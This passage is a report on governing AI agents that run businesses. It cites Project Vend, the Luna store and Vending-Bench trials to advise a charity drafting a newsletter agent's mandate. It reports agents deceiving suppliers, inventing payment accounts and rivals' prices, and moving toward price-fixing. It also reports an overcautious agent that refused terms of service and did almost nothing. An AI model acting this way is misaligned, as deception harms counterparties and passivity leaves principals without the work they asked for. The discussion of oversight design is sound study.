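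The shop lost money. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks it could have bought online for $15. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they made up almost all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

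Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report under the same title, covers a longer trial with newer models and more controls. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person was involved in every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on the French site Developpez, the best models were running the office machine profitably by late 2025.

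Anthropic considered the compulsory procedures one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but the trial can't show how much the procedures helped, because the models had also improved and the customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Another new control was an AI chief executive that set targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Much of the generosity had moved to other categories, as risk can move into derivatives when a client bans borrowing but not derivatives. The newsletter's spending cap should therefore also cover prizes, refunds and free tickets. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which is a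 good reason for the newsletter's approvals to come from a person.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists try to exploit the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that that agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a store and turn a profit. Luna made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the shop had made sales but no profit. The rent, $7,500 a month or $270,000 over the three-year lease, may be part of the reason.

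Agents do better in simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard in September 2026, with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average.

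Andon Labs ran another real-money test, called Make Me a Million-Bench, in late 2026. Three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes rules that resemble a very short mandate. They banned unsolicited sales messages and the sale of anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a loss of $2,742.

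GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It lost an average of only $89 per business because it spent very little on advertising. Faisal says it also refused to accept websites' terms of service. The losses aren't very informative, since few businesses would make a profit in 77 hours. The ranking is more relevant to the charity, because it shows that an agent can score well on cost by doing almost nothing. The trustees would notice such an agent by the March review, because it would miss the newsletter's target for new readers. They should also list the services whose terms the agent may accept, or a cautious agent may never place an advertisement.

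### Which failures a clause would have caught

The table sets some of these agents' failures beside the clause that might have prevented each one.

| Failure | Relevant clause | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Sell nothing for less than it cost | Yes, because software could block the sale |
| Inventing a payment account | Take payment details only from the fact sheet | Yes, if software inserted them |
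| Agreeing to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958 | Get a person's approval for every contract | Probably, if the person checked the law |
| Offering someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | Hire nobody | Partly, since the agent could still make the offer in a message |
| Accepting an employee as its new chief executive after an unproven claim about votes | Follow only the version in the locked folder | Yes |
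| Forgetting the shop's attendance policy | Have software compare shifts with the policy | Yes |
| Turning down $100 for drinks that cost $15 | None, because the agent exceeded no limit | No, though a review of refused requests might reveal it |
| Inventing rivals' prices when bargaining with suppliers | Mislead nobody | Only if the agent obeyed or someone read its emails |

These clauses are easy to write after reading about the failures. Most shop owners would have thought of a minimum price in advance, but hardly any would have foreseen a legal problem with a contract for onions. A colleague stopped that contract because they happened to know the law. A mandate can't provide such knowledge, but requiring approval for contracts gives someone who has it a chance to use it.

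An agent may also write rules that its monitoring doesn't cover. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory. According to News Anyway, a separate system constantly compares Luna's conduct with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. But Luna had written the attendance policy itself, so that system may have had nothing to compare the lateness with. If the newsletter agent promises readers a reply within two days, someone should add that promise to the rules the software checks.

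Dishonesty is the hardest failure to prevent with a mandate clause. In Andon Labs' tests, the three newest models all deceived suppliers, though none colluded with competitors. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark instructs models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which practically invites deception. An agent whose mandate forbids misleading anyone might well behave better.

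The clause might not be enough. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate American competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. Training can reduce such behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. This doesn't prove that honesty lowers earnings, since Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. The newsletter's trustees should make sure the 50 emails they read in March include some to advertisers and newspapers as well as readers.

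### Authority that changes with the task

Under the draft, the agent's authority changes only if the trustees change it in March. Tomašev and colleagues would adjust it continuously. In their framework, whoever delegates a task first considers features such as how much harm a mistake could do, how easy the result is to check, and whether it can be undone. An agent without a good record starts with low spending caps and compulsory oversight, and gains freedom as its record improves. If its reputation suddenly drops or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels its permissions and those of any agents it has passed work to.

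The framework also lets the delegator move work to another agent halfway through, for example if the task changes, the agent overspends or stops responding, or a piece of its work fails a check. If the failed step is reversible, the system may reassign it automatically. If the step is irreversible and important, the system must stop the work or call a person.

A mandate that widens as the agent builds a record of correct work is better than a fixed one when the agent does many similar tasks that someone can check. Suppose a museum wants 3,000 object labels translated. A fixed limit would be too loose for the first label or too tight for the last. If an agent has completed n tasks without a mistake, its error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 correct labels, this upper bound is about 1%, so the museum could sensibly check fewer of them.

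The newsletter agent will send only six issues. Even if all six are good, its error rate could still be 39%, so the manager should keep approving each one. The agent may answer several hundred emails, though, so the trustees could check fewer of those as the evidence builds up. They would have to count difficult emails separately because, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

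Their approach to goals fits the newsletter less well. They want people to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and to keep dividing any task that is too subjective or costly to check. The agent would be given a series of small tasks such as "place a £100 advertisement by Friday", and could complete them all correctly without interesting anyone in ponds. The framework also needs monitoring systems and, in its full form, a market of agents bidding for work, which a charity with one part-time manager doesn't have. The paper doesn't include an experiment that tests the whole framework.

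### The company officer

A company's chief executive usually gets broad powers and general duties instead of a list of permitted actions. In English law, a director must act within the company's constitution, promote the company's success, exercise independent judgement, take reasonable care and avoid conflicts of interest. Courts are reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions, and the board can dismiss a chief executive who makes too many bad ones.

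If an agent has an officer's powers, nobody has to predict what the job will involve. Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 job applicants, arranged rubbish collection and had a security system installed. A shop owner who drew up a closed list of permitted actions might easily have left out rubbish collection. An agent with an officer's powers can also respond quickly. When the pond charity turned to floods, such an agent could have redesigned the newsletter the same day, while the agent bound by the mandate would have had to wait for a new version of it.

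Andon Labs uses this model more literally than most. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with other agents under it handling purchasing, customers and logistics. But people still act as the board. News Anyway reports that staff reviewed and carried out the dismissal Luna recommended, and would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

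Those arrangements matter because a general duty works only if someone can enforce it. English law requires every company to have at least one human director, so software can do an officer's work but can't be a company's only director. Broad powers therefore suit a business that nobody could describe in advance, with an owner who can afford to lose the money and experienced people who watch the agent closely. An experimental shop with a well-funded parent company meets these conditions, but the pond charity doesn't. An agent with an officer's powers might have bought the mailing list in February because it judged that the purchase would promote the charity's success.

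### Developers' written principles

AI developers also publish rules for their own models, which apply whether or not a client writes a mandate. OpenAI's Model Spec asks a model that works with a lot of autonomy to stay within a scope agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, what tools and information it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The scope also needs a time limit or something similar, so the work can't continue indefinitely without fresh approval.

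Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Its model for good conduct is an exemplary professional, who stays within the authorised task, handles other people's information responsibly and raises concerns while respecting the client's decision. Because waiting for an answer can take a lot of time during long tasks, it encourages Claude to continue what work it can while asking questions, and to make choices that people can easily see and reverse. It advises particular caution just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

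These principles have an advantage over a mandate because developers can train models to follow them in situations no client has imagined. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic employees tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances. The agent refused, although the published part of its instructions didn't mention such requests. A current model might likewise turn down the mailing list because people dislike spam, even if the trustees had written nothing about it.

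The same shopkeeper gave away a metal cube. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' business mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which led them to act more like a friend who wants to be nice than a shopkeeper. General principles also can't include the charity's £5,000 limit, the date of its next open day or its preference for readers outside two towns. The charity has no say if the developer revises the principles.

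For a short job with little at stake, a developer's principles and a one-line request are usually enough. If an agent books a £12 meeting room for the wrong afternoon, the manager can rebook it faster than they could write a clause about meeting rooms. Tomašev and colleagues also exempt brief, predictable and unimportant tasks from their framework, because the precautions could take more effort than the task is worth. For the newsletter, the scope that OpenAI's rules require would contain much the same terms as the draft mandate, so the trustees would have to write most of those terms either way.
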